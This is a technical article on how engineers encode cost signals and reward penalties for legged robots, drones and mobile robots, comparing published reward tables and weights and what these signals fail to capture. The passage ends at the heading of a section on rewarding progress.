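# What engineers encode as cost signals for physical robots, and what those signals miss

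## How a robot is told what to avoid

A cost signal is a number that a robot's software computes from the robot's state or actions, and that engineers design the software to keep low. Legged robots, drones and self-driving cars all use cost signals, which might measure how far a knee joint has turned past a chosen angle, how hard a foot hits the floor, or how close a planned path runs to a parked van. No sensor directly measures the harms people care about, such as a cracked gearbox or an injured pedestrian, so engineers pick quantities that the software can compute and that tend to rise when damage is near. The robot's behavior depends on how well those quantities track the damage and how heavily the software weighs each one against completing the task.

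### The weighted sum

Most robots have several things to avoid and at least one thing to achieve, and software that ranks whole courses of action needs a single number to rank them by. The usual recipe is to multiply each quantity by a weight and add up the results:

$$J = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_n c_n$$

Each $c$ is one cost, each $w$ is the weight given to that cost, and the software chooses actions that keep $J$ small. In robot learning, engineers usually reverse the sign. They write a reward function, which the robot learns to make large, and give each cost a negative weight. Such a negative term is called a penalty. *Rewards*, a page in the documentation of the robot simulation and training toolkit mjlab, gives an example with a weight of 1.0 on staying "alive" and −0.0001 on joint torque. The small torque weight does not by itself mean that the penalty is small, because the torque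 term may run into the thousands before weighting, while the alive term never exceeds 1.

Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged. Shi and Knox (2026) use this fact in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* to simplify the search for good weights. They use a linear sum partly because people can read it. In *Constraints as Rewards*, a Sony paper on teaching a robot to stand up, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) observe that there is no systematic procedure for tuning either the weights or the terms. Engineers tune them by trial and error, based on what the robot does.

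Engineers use the sum in one of two places. In reinforcement learning, they use it to train a policy, which is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into actions. The policy runs through many practice episodes, mostly in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts it to favour actions that led to more reward. The trained policy then runs on the robot, normally without the reward function.

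Model predictive control computes the sum on the robot itself, many times a second. The controller predicts where a short sequence of actions would lead, finds the cheapest sequence it can, carries out the first action and starts over. Hanover, Loquercio and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Drone Racing*, give the form that many racing drones use:

$$\min_{u}\; x_N^{T}Qx_N+\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left(x_k^{T}Qx_k+u_k^{T}Ru_k\right)\quad\text{with}\quad u_{\min}\le u_k\le u_{\max}$$

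Here $x_k$ is the predicted state at step $k$, and $u_k$ is the command to the rotors. For a drone following a reference path, the state is its deviation from that path. The matrices $Q$ and $R$ hold the weights, so the formula is still a weighted sum of squared deviation and squared effort.

Other controllers score candidate plans instead of using calculus. One example is the *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller* in Nav2, an open-source navigation package for mobile robots. By default, it generates 1,000 random variations on its current plan and simulates each one 2.8 seconds ahead. It then scores the variations and combines them, giving more weight to those with lower penalties. Its default weights include 5.0 for making progress along the path and 3.81 for closeness to obstacles. A predicted collision adds a penalty of 1,000,000.

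### A fast path and a slow one

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door by two routes. The fast one takes 8 seconds, 6 of them within half a metre of a wall. The slow one takes 12 seconds and never comes that close. Let $c_1$ be the travel time and $c_2$ the time spent within half a metre of the wall, both in seconds, and set $w_1$, the weight on travel time, to 1.

| Route | Travel time | Time near wall | J if w₂ = 0.5 | J if w₂ = 1 |
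|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, near the wall | 8 | 6 | 11 | 14 |
| Slow, far from the wall | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

When $w_2$ is 0.5, the robot takes the fast route, which has a total cost of 11 against 12 for the slow one. When $w_2$ is 1, the fast route's cost rises to 14, so the robot takes the slow one. The choice switches at $w_2 = 2/3$, where 6 seconds near the wall add the same cost as 4 seconds of delay. The wall, the robot and its sensors are the same in each case. Whoever set the weight decided how much delay the robot should accept to avoid a second near the wall, possibly without thinking of it in those terms.

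The example also gives the same $c_2$ to a robot that skims the wall at 1 centimetre and one that keeps 45 centimetres away, so skimming scores better if it saves a tenth of a second. Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* instead describes a cost that decays exponentially with distance from the obstacle, out to a default radius of 0.55 metres. With the default decay factor of 10, the formula in Nav2's code reduces the cost by about 63 per cent for every further 10 centimetres of clearance.

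Poorly balanced weights can also make real robot software too cautious. According to Nav2's tuning notes, a robot that starts in open space may refuse to enter any area with even a slight cost if the obstacle weight is disproportionately high compared with the path-following weight, because staying put scores better than making progress. The notes suggest raising the path-following weight, but not too far.

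### Penalties, constraints, terminations and safety checks

Of these four devices, only a penalty explicitly lets the robot trade the thing to avoid against other goals. In the wall example, any amount of wall-hugging is acceptable if it saves enough time. A very large weight, such as Nav2's million for a collision, makes this trade unrealistic but still possible. Despite its name, Nav2's "Constraint Critic" is also a penalty, because it adds a cost, with a default weight of 4.0, to candidate paths that break the robot's motion limits.

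A constraint proper stands outside the sum. In the drone formula above, the limits $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ bound the rotor commands, and no saving in $J$ lets the solver exceed them. The price is that sometimes no solution satisfies every constraint at once, and then the engineers need a fallback. Constraints in reinforcement learning are softer than they sound. Written out step by step, the general form that Ishihara and colleagues use is

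$$\text{average of}\;\big(g(0)+\gamma\,g(1)+\gamma^{2}g(2)+\dots+\gamma^{T}g(T)\big)\;\ge\;0$$

where $g(t)$ measures how well the robot respects the limit at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The average runs over everything the policy might do. The limit therefore holds on average, and a single run may break it unless the permitted rate is zero. Even then the training only approximates the condition, typically by raising the weight on a limit for as long as the policy breaks it.

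Termination ends a training episode when some event occurs. Ishihara and colleagues train Tachyon 3, a Sony robot with six telescopic wheeled legs, and stop the episode whenever a hip joint turns faster than 2.0 radians per second. The robot then loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. That loss can be large, but it is finite. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one point of reward per step, all future reward is worth at most 100 points, so a violent movement that immediately earned more than that would still leave the robot with a higher total.

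If the rewards for an episode's remaining steps would add up to a negative number, ending the episode early is a gain, and the algorithm will favour policies that make the robot fall over. Toolkits have ways to counter this. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* includes a reward for every step survived and a penalty for episodes that end for any reason other than running out of time. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* offers an option that clips each step's total reward at zero, so that surviving a step never counts against the robot. But once penalties have pushed a step's total down to zero, a harder impact in that step doesn't reduce the reward any further. Termination also applies only during training, so a rule that ends an episode when a joint turns too fast has no effect on the finished robot.

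A separate safety check uses no score, so it can't trade safety for performance. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* reads the sensors directly, bypassing both the map of costs and the planner, and cuts the robot's speed when a collision looks imminent. Nav2 compares it to a certified safety scanner that watches a box around the robot, but the monitor runs on an ordinary processor with any kind of sensor. It still has blind spots, such as objects the sensors miss. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how simulators differ from real machines, points out that engineers commonly install such mechanisms on the hardware but leave them out of the simulation, so a learned policy may react badly to an intervention that was absent from its training.

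### Why engineers use proxies

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm that matters. Engineers use proxies partly because serious harm, such as a broken leg, is too rare and too expensive to supply the thousands of examples a learning algorithm needs. Shi and Knox also note that the things people fundamentally want are typically not measurable as stated. In their worked table, "minimize collisions" becomes peak acceleration or jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. This is a sensible proxy because crashes produce spikes in these quantities. However, an emergency stop that saves a cyclist also produces a spike, while a heavy vehicle rolling slowly over someone's foot may hardly register.

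Shi and Knox list two further ways for a proxy to go wrong. The quantity may not be observable during training, in which case they suggest using something earlier in the causal chain. The policy may also score well on the proxy without behaving as intended. For this they suggest using several different proxies, chosen so that scoring well on all of them at once requires behaviour close to what the designer wanted. It is hard to know whether a designer can find such a set, and the framework assumes that suitable proxies exist.

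Even careful proxies discard information. Tachyon 3 counts as fallen when more than five wheel joints are higher than the hip joints, and contact between its body and the floor is a yes-or-no signal, so a brush counts the same as a slam. Engineers also need proxies for success. Hanover and colleagues observe that following a reference path is the wrong objective for a race, where the aim is to finish in the least time, but that predicting all the way to the finish takes too much computation to do in flight.

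### The gap between simulator and hardware

Harm is also hard to simulate, and most training happens in simulators. Aljalbout and colleagues separate two ideas that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The performance gap is the difference in how well a given policy $\pi$ scores in each:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

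Here $J$ is expected total reward, so higher is better. A policy trained in an imperfect simulator can still work well on the physical robot if it is robust to the differences between the two.

The quantities closest to physical damage are among those that simulators handle worst. To save computing time, simulators reduce contact to points or to springs and dampers, and replace the robot's shape with simple volumes that they check at discrete moments. They rarely model batteries and often leave out wear and heat, so a penalty on motor temperature has no effect in a simulator that doesn't compute temperature. For two-legged robots, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that even small errors in contact stiffness, friction or terrain shape can change the forces under the feet and the timing of the gait, so a robot that seemed to satisfy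 a contact-force penalty in training may not satisfy it on a real floor. *Physical AI* (2026) also lists contact among the major sources of the gap between simulation and reality, along with errors in estimating the robot's state and accumulated delays between sensing and movement.

The simulator can also supply too much information. Aljalbout and colleagues mention rewards and terminations that rely on exact knowledge of every collision, which the real robot does not have. They also warn that a policy may score very well in simulation by exploiting errors in the model, and that running it on hardware can endanger the robot and people nearby.

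### Bad cost, bad perception or bad search

When a robot does damage, the cost signal is only one possible cause. *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Andrew Ng, gives a test for finding the cause, using the example of a 32-pound autonomous helicopter. The cost was the squared distance between the helicopter's actual and intended positions. The test applies when the learned controller flies much worse than a human pilot. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in the air, Ng blames the simulator. Otherwise, the next step is to compare the cost of the human's flight with the cost of the controller's. If the human's cost is lower, the algorithm failed to minimize the cost function. If the human flew better without a lower cost, the cost function is wrong, because minimizing it does not produce good flying.

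For robots that have to perceive obstacles, the test should also include replaying the event with the true positions of everything around the robot. A simulator that gives the controller exact positions will hide a perception fault, and Ng's first step would then lead an engineer to blame the simulator. The replay is the equivalent of a method in the same slides for systems made of several components, in which engineers replace each component's output with the true answer and see how much the final result improves. In an invented face-recognition example, perfect background removal raises accuracy from 85 to 85.1 per cent, and adding perfect face detection raises it to 91, so engineers should work on the detector.

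Suppose the delivery robot, with $w_2$ at 0.5, scrapes the wall. If the sensors placed the wall 40 centimetres too far away, perception failed. If the robot followed a third route that cost 14 when the slow route at 12 was available, the optimiser failed, which can easily happen when a planner draws its candidates at random. If the software located the wall correctly, compared both routes correctly and chose the fast one because it cost 11 and the slow one 12, the software worked as built but the cost was incomplete. Real accidents often combine these failures.

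### What counts as a documented case

A documented case must have happened on a physical machine, and the record must include the signal that engineers encoded, what the machine did, and the harm or danger that followed. A near miss qualifies if there is good evidence of the danger. An event caused purely by a perception fault can also qualify, but it isn't evidence of a flaw in the cost signal.

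The best evidence comes from cases where the engineers published the signal and someone observed the harm, as when a paper prints its reward function and reports what broke. A reader can then work out how the signal scored the damaging behaviour. The next best comes from cases where the signal has to be inferred from an official account, such as an accident investigation or a recall filing. These accounts can describe very well what happened and who was hurt. But they may describe the software's priorities without giving the weights, and then nobody outside the company can compute $J$ for the action the machine took, let alone for the safer action it didn't take.

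Simulated, hypothetical and anecdotal events do not count. Excluding simulations loses some information about what a reward function encourages, but a policy that breaks a simulated leg may be exploiting physics that doesn't apply to real legs.

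## What reward tables for legged robots contain

Papers that train legged robots by reinforcement learning often print the whole reward function as a table, with a formula and a weight for each term. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes one such table, with 14 terms for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot with 12 driven joints, and 16 for the Fourier GR-1, a humanoid with 23 driven joints. Two of the terms reward the robot for moving and turning at the commanded speed, and are worth up to 5 and 3 points at each time step. The rest are penalties, mostly for what the joints and feet do or for contact between the ground and other parts of the body.

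### Joint limits

Every simulated robot has a description file, usually in a format called URDF, that gives the range of each joint. A leg that swings to the end of its range hits a mechanical stop, so engineers set a soft limit inside the physical one and penalise movement past it. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, a comparison of two training algorithms on seven legged robots, give a typical formula:

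$$r = w\sum_j\left(\left[q_j-q_j^{\max}\right]_+ + \left[q_j^{\min}-q_j\right]_+\right)$$

Here $q_j$ is the angle of joint $j$ in radians, $q_j^{\max}$ and $q_j^{\min}$ are its soft limits, and $[x]_+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The weight $w$ is negative.

Engineers differ on where to set the soft limit. He and colleagues put it at 90 per cent of the physical limit. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose first author is a different He, puts it at 95 per cent on the Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot. The default in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* is 100 per cent. Unless the user lowers it, the penalty starts only where the joint can hardly go any further, which leaves very little movement to penalise.

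Suppose a joint can turn 2 radians either way from its zero position, and a policy leaves it resting against the stop. On ANYmal-D, the joint is then 0.2 radians past the soft limit. The term has a weight of 1, so the penalty is 0.2 points per step, compared with the 8 available for following commands. On GR-1 the weight is 10, so the penalty for the same posture is 2 points. The formula doesn't include speed, so a joint that slams into its stop gets the same penalty at that instant as one that settles there gently, although separate terms for joint speed and acceleration account for some of the difference.

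Sabatini and colleagues also use the soft limits to bound the joint positions that the policy can command in one of their two algorithms. They report that using the hard limits instead made performance worse. A joint can still exceed the soft limits when its commands stay within them, because a heavy landing can push a knee past the angle its motor is trying to hold.

Engineers also penalise joint speeds and torques that approach their limits. He and colleagues start the penalties at 90 per cent of a joint's maximum speed and 80 per cent of its maximum torque for both of their robots. Their torque weight is 0.2 points per newton-metre on ANYmal-D and 0.002 on GR-1. *Agile But Safe* uses a torque weight of 20, and its penalty starts at 85 per cent of maximum torque.

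### Effort and smoothness

Most tables also penalise effort well below the limits, usually by squaring the torque at each joint and adding up the results. Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, an earlier paper on the 45-kilogram Digit humanoid, penalise mechanical power instead:

$$r=-0.0005\,\left|\tau\cdot\dot q\right|$$

where $\tau$ holds the motor torques and $\dot q$ the motor speeds. They give two reasons for the term, which are to save energy and to "prevent hardware damage". It's a strange proxy for damage. A motor that pushes hard against a joint that isn't turning delivers no mechanical power, so it costs nothing here, even though the current through its windings heats it. The formula as printed also adds up the joints before taking the absolute value, so a joint that absorbs power can cancel one that produces it.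 Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction*, avoid the cancellation by taking the absolute value joint by joint. They trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints in their setup.

Two more terms make the motion smooth. One penalises squared joint acceleration, with a tiny weight because the squares are huge. At ANYmal-D's weight of 0.00000025, a single joint accelerating at 1,000 radians per second squared incurs a penalty of 0.25 points. The other penalises the action rate, the squared change in the policy's output from one step to the next. Its weight is 0.005 in the ANYmal-D table and 1.0 in Menlo's *Reward Design*, the developer's account of how it trained the legs of its Asimov humanoid. These weights aren't directly comparable, even though one is 200 times the other, because training code often rescales the policy's output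 before it reaches the joints. Context7's *legged gym*, a copy of an example configuration for the open training code legged_gym, multiplies the output by 0.5. With that setting, an output change of 0.2 moves the target angle by 0.1 radians.

### Slipping, stepping and stamping

The usual slip penalty is proportional to the speed of a foot while it touches the ground. Sabatini and colleagues count a foot as touching the ground when the simulated force on it has recently exceeded 1 newton. They set the penalty at 0.25 points per metre per second on the Unitree H1 humanoid and 0.1 on the G1. He and colleagues use 0.5 on ANYmal-D and 1.0 on GR-1.

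A robot that never lifts its feet avoids many of these penalties, so tables commonly include a reward for time in the air. Menlo uses one to discourage shuffling. Sun and colleagues give 0.2 points for each second that a foot has been in its current phase, up to 0.4 seconds, and only while exactly one foot is on the ground. Other terms keep the robot from spending too much time in the air. *Agile But Safe* subtracts 20 points whenever all four feet are off the ground, because the body is then uncontrollable.

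Some tables include a separate term for foot clearance, the height to which a swinging foot rises. Radosavovic and colleagues compare each foot's height with a preset path and multiply the squared error by 50, so a foot 10 centimetres too low reduces the reward by 0.5 points. Sun and colleagues penalise stumbling instead, subtracting 2 points when the horizontal force on a foot exceeds the vertical force, and deliberately prescribe no lift height. Menlo has a similar stumble penalty with a weight of 1.25.

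The penalty on footfall force is the closest the tables come to measuring something that could break a leg. The standard penalty applies only above a threshold, since a foot has to carry the robot's weight. On ANYmal-D the threshold is 700 newtons, about the weight of a 71-kilogram person, and each further newton deducts 0.000025 points. A 1,700-newton footfall therefore deducts 0.025 points, compared with the 8 available for following commands. A footfall would have to reach 40,700 newtons to incur the same penalty as a shank (lower leg) brushing a rock. He et al. list stamping among the style terms, which are meant to produce natural-looking movement, and this may explain why the penalty is so small.

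Menlo penalizes hard footfalls on Asimov for a different reason, to discourage stomping and protect the real robot from impact loads. The penalty starts at about 350 newtons and has a weight of 0.0005. If it grows in proportion to the excess force, as it does on ANYmal-D, a footfall 1,000 newtons over the threshold subtracts 0.5 points, while the base weights for following commands add up to 1.5. Relative to the rewards for following commands, a newton of excess force would then count about a hundred times as much on Asimov as on ANYmal-D.

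The G1 table has a threshold of 500 newtons and an odd sign. Sun and colleagues print the term as

$$r = +0.005\,\min(f_z-500,\;400)\quad\text{when } f_z>500$$

where $f_z$ is the vertical force on the foot in newtons. As written, this rewards stamping. A foot that presses down at 900 newtons earns 2 points, as much as following both speed commands perfectly. The accompanying text describes the term as encouraging appropriate ground forces and calls the 400-newton cap the maximum reward, so it isn't obvious whether the plus is a misprint. The robot went through about 20 hours of outdoor testing without a failure, including a walk of about 3.2 kilometres, but that doesn't settle the sign either. With a plus or a minus, every force above 900 newtons scores the same.

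For Digit, Radosavovic and colleagues multiply the force on each foot by the foot's velocity and penalise the product at 0.002 points per watt, with no threshold. A foot that meets the ground at half a metre per second with a force of 1,000 newtons along its direction of travel incurs a penalty of 1 point, equal to the reward for staying upright for that step. A stationary foot incurs no penalty, however much weight it carries. This seems to separate impact from support better than a threshold does, although it depends on the simulator modelling the brief impact force accurately.

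### How a simulator counts a collision

In most of these tables a "collision" is a count. The engineer lists some parts of the body, the simulator computes the contact force on each, and the code counts how many of those forces exceed a threshold:

$$n=\sum_{b\in B}\mathbb{1}\left(\lVert F_b\rVert>F_{\min}\right)$$

$B$ is the list of body parts, $F_b$ is the contact force on part $b$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Sun and colleagues set $F_{\min}$ at 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple, and subtract 1 point for each part over the threshold. As with Tachyon 3, a brush therefore gets the same penalty as a slam. The penalty also doesn't depend on what the robot touched.

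The choice of which body parts to include in a contact penalty matters as much as the penalty's weight. For ANYmal-D, He and colleagues count only contacts on the shanks. Contact between the torso and the terrain ends the episode with a 200-point penalty, and neither rule covers the thighs. GR-1 has the same torso rule but no contact count, so a blow to a hand or thigh isn't penalized directly. The example configuration for legged_gym counts contacts on the thighs and shanks, ends the episode when the base touches something, and leaves out the hips. Asimov's only contact count is for the robot hitting itself, and Digit's reward has no such term. Sun and colleagues count contacts on every part except the ankles.

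Feet are usually left off the list because they have to touch the ground, so a swinging foot that kicks something doesn't count as a collision either. Other terms can penalize the kick, as stumble penalties do to some extent.

Contact sometimes helps the robot. On real terrain, ANYmal-D used a knee to climb a large rock, and used knee support to recover when its feet slipped and sank into loose debris. The simulator would probably have counted both as shank collisions, with a penalty of 1 point each per step, and a policy that always avoided them might have got stuck or fallen.

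*Agile But Safe* replaces the count with a flat penalty. If the base, a thigh or a calf touches anything, or a foot hits something horizontally, the step loses 100 points, whether one part made contact or five. At the robot's top speed of 3.1 metres per second, the term that rewards fast running adds about 6.9 points per step, so one step of contact cancels about 15 steps of running. The same table subtracts 20 points for each newton-metre of torque above the soft limit, so a motor that exceeds its limit by 5 newton-metres receives the same penalty as running into a wall. The system also uses a second network to estimate whether the running policy is about to fail, and switches to a recovery policy if so. The recovery policy's reward allows knee contact with the ground because it helps the robot brake.

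A robot that has to squeeze through gaps can't treat every touch as a disaster. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *PPL*, trained the four-legged Unitree Go2 to crawl through low tunnels without cameras, so that it detects the ceiling by bumping into it. They count contacts on the thighs, shanks and feet, presumably leaving out ordinary steps. For the head, base and hips they add a term that depends on force. For the head it is

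$$\lambda\left(1-e^{-\mu\lVert f^{xy}\rVert}\right)+c$$

where $f^{xy}$ is the horizontal part of the contact force, $c$ is 1 if there is contact and 0 if there isn't, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are scaling factors for which the paper gives no values. The whole expression has a weight of −2.5.

Here a harder push does increase the penalty, but only up to a point, because the exponential flattens out. Vertical force enters only through $c$, so a robot that pushes its back straight up against the ceiling is penalised for touching it but not for how hard it presses. The force term is meant to help the robot learn, not to protect the robot or the ceiling. Ma and colleagues found that contact counts alone gave the learning algorithm too little information, and they chose horizontal force because it is what stops the robot from moving forward. The real robot, which is 20 centimetres high when it crouches,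 got through a 22-centimetre tunnel in 90 per cent of ten trials forwards and backwards, and in 70 per cent sideways.

### Six robots side by side

The weights below are in points per time step. "None" means the published table has no such term. The columns use different scales, so each weight is best compared with the reward at the top of its column.

| Term | ANYmal-D | Go1 | Go2 | G1 | H1 | Asimov |
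|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | He and colleagues | *Agile But Safe* | Ma and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Sabatini and colleagues | Menlo |
| Most it can earn for moving as told | 8 | 10 while running, more near the goal | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 before scaling |
| Joint past soft limit, per radian | −1 | −20 | none | −2 | −1 | none |
| Squared torque, per (N·m)² | −0.00002 | −0.0005 | −0.0001 | none; −0.001 per watt | none | −0.0002 |
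| Squared joint acceleration, per (rad/s²)² | −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | −2 × 10⁻⁷ | −2 × 10⁻⁷ | −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | none |
| Action rate, per squared unit of output | −0.005 | none | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.005 | −1 |
| Foot slip, per m/s | −0.5 | none | −0.5, speed squared | −0.25 | −0.25 | none |
| Foot force, per newton | −0.000025 above 700 N | none | none | +0.005 from 500 to 900 N, as printed | none | −0.0005 above about 350 N |
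| Contact on other parts | −1 per shank | −100 for any | −2.5 per part, plus force | −1 per part except ankles | none | −1, self-contact |
| Failure that ends the episode | −200 | none | none | −200 | −200 | none |

The same weight can matter more for one robot than for another. Three of the robots lose 200 points when a failure ends the episode. H1 needs 100 steps, or two seconds, of perfect tracking to earn that many points, while ANYmal-D can earn them in 25 steps.

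### One time step, with real weights

Sabatini and colleagues took their reward functions unchanged from Isaac Lab, a simulation and training toolkit, so many users start from the same weights for ANYmal. The next table uses an invented state. The robot should walk at 1 metre per second but is moving at 0.8, one of the listed body parts is touching something, and the robot earns no reward for foot air time.

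| Term | State | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed, weight 1.0 | 0.2 m/s too slow | +0.852 |
| Turning speed, weight 0.5 | off by 0.1 rad/s | +0.480 |
| Vertical speed, weight −2.0 | 0.1 m/s | −0.020 |
| Pitching, weight −0.05 | 0.4 rad/s | −0.008 |
| Torque, weight −0.00001 | 20 N·m at each of 12 joints | −0.048 |
| Joint acceleration, weight −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 rad/s² at each joint | −0.030 |
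| Action rate, weight −0.01 | each output changes by 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Unwanted contact, weight −1.0 | one body part | −1.000 |

The step's total is about 0.22 points, or 1.22 without the contact. The penalty for the contact is about nine times as large as all the other penalties combined. If a second body part also made contact, the total would be negative.

The effort penalties are small enough that the policy can raise its score by using much more torque to go faster. Raising the torque of one motor from 20 to 60 newton-metres subtracts another 0.032 points. If the extra push brings the robot from 0.8 to 0.9 metres per second, the speed term rises by about 0.11, so the policy gains more than three times what it loses. This ANYmal table also has no weight for joint limits or foot force. Pressing a knee against its stop or landing hard would affect the score only through changes in speed,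 torque and acceleration.

### Defaults in open training code

Training code usually comes with a reward table for each supported robot, but the defaults omit some penalties for some robots. The Isaac Lab tables that Sabatini and colleagues reproduce penalise unwanted contact for two versions of ANYmal, but not for the other five robots: the four-legged Unitree A1, Go1 and Go2, and the humanoids H1 and G1. Only the two humanoids have a joint-limit penalty. It covers only the ankles on G1, and Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*, a copy of the H1 settings, shows the same for H1. A policy can therefore drive H1's knees to the end of their range without any penalty from this term. H1 also has no torque penalty, while G1's torque weight is 0.00000015 for the hips, knees and ankles.

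A policy trained on the defaults will not necessarily damage a robot. These tables are for teaching a simulated robot to walk, and other terms, such as those for acceleration and deviation from a normal posture, discourage some of the same behaviour. But a high score is weak evidence that a gait is suitable for hardware. Sabatini and colleagues note that policies with high final rewards on G1 did not always move naturally, and suggest that the reward design may need revision.

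The defaults can also weaken the other penalties, since LeggedGym-Ex clips negative totals to zero unless the user turns that option off.

### What model predictive controllers encode

Model predictive controllers for legged robots have a cost of the same general form as the drone controller's, but they treat many of the things a reward table penalises as constraints. A typical controller limits joint torques and requires the sideways force at each foot to stay below what friction can supply. *Agile But Safe* reports that some controllers also treat the distance to each obstacle as a constraint, and that the robots that used them moved at less than half a metre per second.

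Planners of this kind can also rule out footholds that are too small. In simulation, He and colleagues compared their policy with DTC, an earlier controller in which a learned policy follows a model-based planner. DTC succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time on small stepping stones and on beams 15 centimetres wide. They attribute this mainly to the planner's minimum foothold size, which was larger than the available surfaces, so the policy received guidance it couldn't follow. A reward table doesn't cause this failure, since a policy can always step on the small stone and incur a penalty. Constraints also hold only in the controller's model of the robot, so if the map is wrong or a foot slips, the real robot can violate a limit that the planned motion satisfied.

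### What the tables leave out

None of the reward tables discussed here has a term for motor temperature, wear, noise, force on a person or damage to the surroundings. Some of their terms are related to these harms, but mostly loosely.

Squared torque is the nearest thing to a heat penalty, because the heat produced in a motor's windings rises roughly with the square of its torque. But the term is summed over all the joints, so twelve motors at 20 newton-metres incur about the same penalty as one motor at 69 with the other eleven idle, although the single motor is far more likely to overheat. The term also doesn't account for how long a motor has been working, so a motor that has been under heavy load for ten minutes incurs no more penalty per step than one that has just started at the same torque.

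Wear also accumulates. Penalties on slip, acceleration and jerky commands probably make gears and foot pads last longer, but they don't account for the wear already on the robot. Noise has no term of its own, and a stamping penalty will reduce noise only if its weight is large enough to change the gait.

The tables have no terms for people. On the real robot, the policies in *Agile But Safe* dodged a moving person, a swinging leg and a stroller. In training, the obstacles were cylinders with a radius of 40 centimetres, and the penalty for touching one was 100 points at any speed. Such a penalty can teach a robot to avoid people as it would any other obstacle, but it gives the policy no reason to hit a person more gently when it can't avoid contact, or to hit the wall instead.

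A robot's surroundings affect its reward only through the forces they exert on it. Ma and colleagues tested their crawling robot under a bicycle, under a seat and through a gap in a banister. Their reward would count the bicycle's resistance as horizontal force on the robot's head or back, but it has no term for knocking the bicycle over.

A robot may have protections that its reward leaves out. A motor controller can cut the power when a motor gets hot, and a separate safety check can stop the robot near a person, whatever the policy learned. Laboratory records are the place to look for broken gears, overheating and limits on contact with people, because they come from work with physical robots.

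### What published tables cannot show about commercial robots

Most of the robots in these papers are commercial products, but most of the researchers don't work for the makers. They bought or borrowed a robot and trained their own policy for it. The reward is specific to that policy, so two policies for the same robot model can have completely different rewards. For example, Sun and colleagues penalise contact on every part of the G1 except the ankles, while the Isaac Lab table for the G1 has no contact penalty.

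Menlo is the exception because it published a table for its own robot, but several of the weights change during training and the page doesn't give their final values. Menlo also reports that getting the policy to work on hardware depended less on reward design than on better models of the motors and sensor timing, and on limiting the policy to information the real robot could supply.

These papers don't give the reward weights for the software that Unitree or Agility Robotics ships to customers. They also don't show whether that software uses a learned policy, which penalties its engineers chose, or what limits the motor controllers enforce underneath it.

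## What cost functions for drones contain

Cost functions for drones are shorter than the reward tables for legged robots, because a drone has no leg joints to overextend and almost any contact with a solid object can end its flight. Most of the terms depend on where the drone is, how fast it turns and how close it comes to an obstacle. Some engineers compute a path and have a controller follow it, while others train a policy that flies the drone directly.

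### Planned flight

Many planners for four-rotor drones minimise snap, which is the fourth derivative of position with respect to time. Mellinger and Kumar published the method in 2011. The planner looks for a path $p(t)$ that passes through the required points in a total time $T$ and keeps this cost low:

$$J=\int_0^T\left\lVert\frac{d^4p}{dt^4}\right\rVert^2dt$$

The fourth derivative of position, called snap, matters because the rotors push only along the drone's own vertical axis, so the drone has to tilt to accelerate sideways. The acceleration determines the tilt, the rate of change of acceleration determines how fast the drone rotates, and the snap determines how hard the rotors must twist the body. A path with low snap lets the rotors change speed gently.

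The formula has no term for obstacles and does not reward speed. Flying the same path in half the time multiplies the snap by 16 and its square by 256. Because the flight lasts half as long, the total cost rises by a factor of 128. A planner free to choose $T$ would make the flight as slow as possible, so engineers either fix $T$ or add a separate cost for time.

Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much time this smoothness adds to a lap. On three simulated tracks, minimum-snap laps took 12.2, 15.1 and 23.8 seconds. A method that takes much longer to compute, but approximates the fastest possible lap, gave 8.1, 6.2 and 11.4 seconds.

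To keep the path away from obstacles, planners often add a penalty that begins at a chosen safe distance:

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\sum_k\max\left(0,\;d_{\text{safe}}-d_k\right)^2$$

Here $d_k$ is the distance from the $k$-th point on the path to the nearest obstacle. With a safe distance of 1 metre, a point half a metre from a wall adds 0.25 to the penalty and a point touching the wall adds 1. Because touching the wall adds only four times as much as passing it at half a metre, the planner may choose a path that touches the wall if that path is smoother, unless the penalty's weight is large or a later check rejects the plan. The penalty also doesn't depend on the drone's speed.

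As in the racing controller described earlier, thrust limits usually enter as constraints, one for each rotor:

$$f_{\min}\le f_i(t)\le f_{\max},\qquad i=1,\dots,4$$

The fastest possible flight keeps reaching these limits, because any unused thrust could have saved time. But a rotor at full thrust can't speed up to correct an error, such as one caused by a gust of wind. Engineers can keep some thrust in reserve by giving the planner a lower limit than the real one. For their real flights, Song and colleagues generated a path for a drone with thrust 3.3 times its weight, while the physical drone could produce about 4 times its weight. The physical drone reached 60 kilometres per hour but still strayed far from the planned path.

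### Rewarding progress

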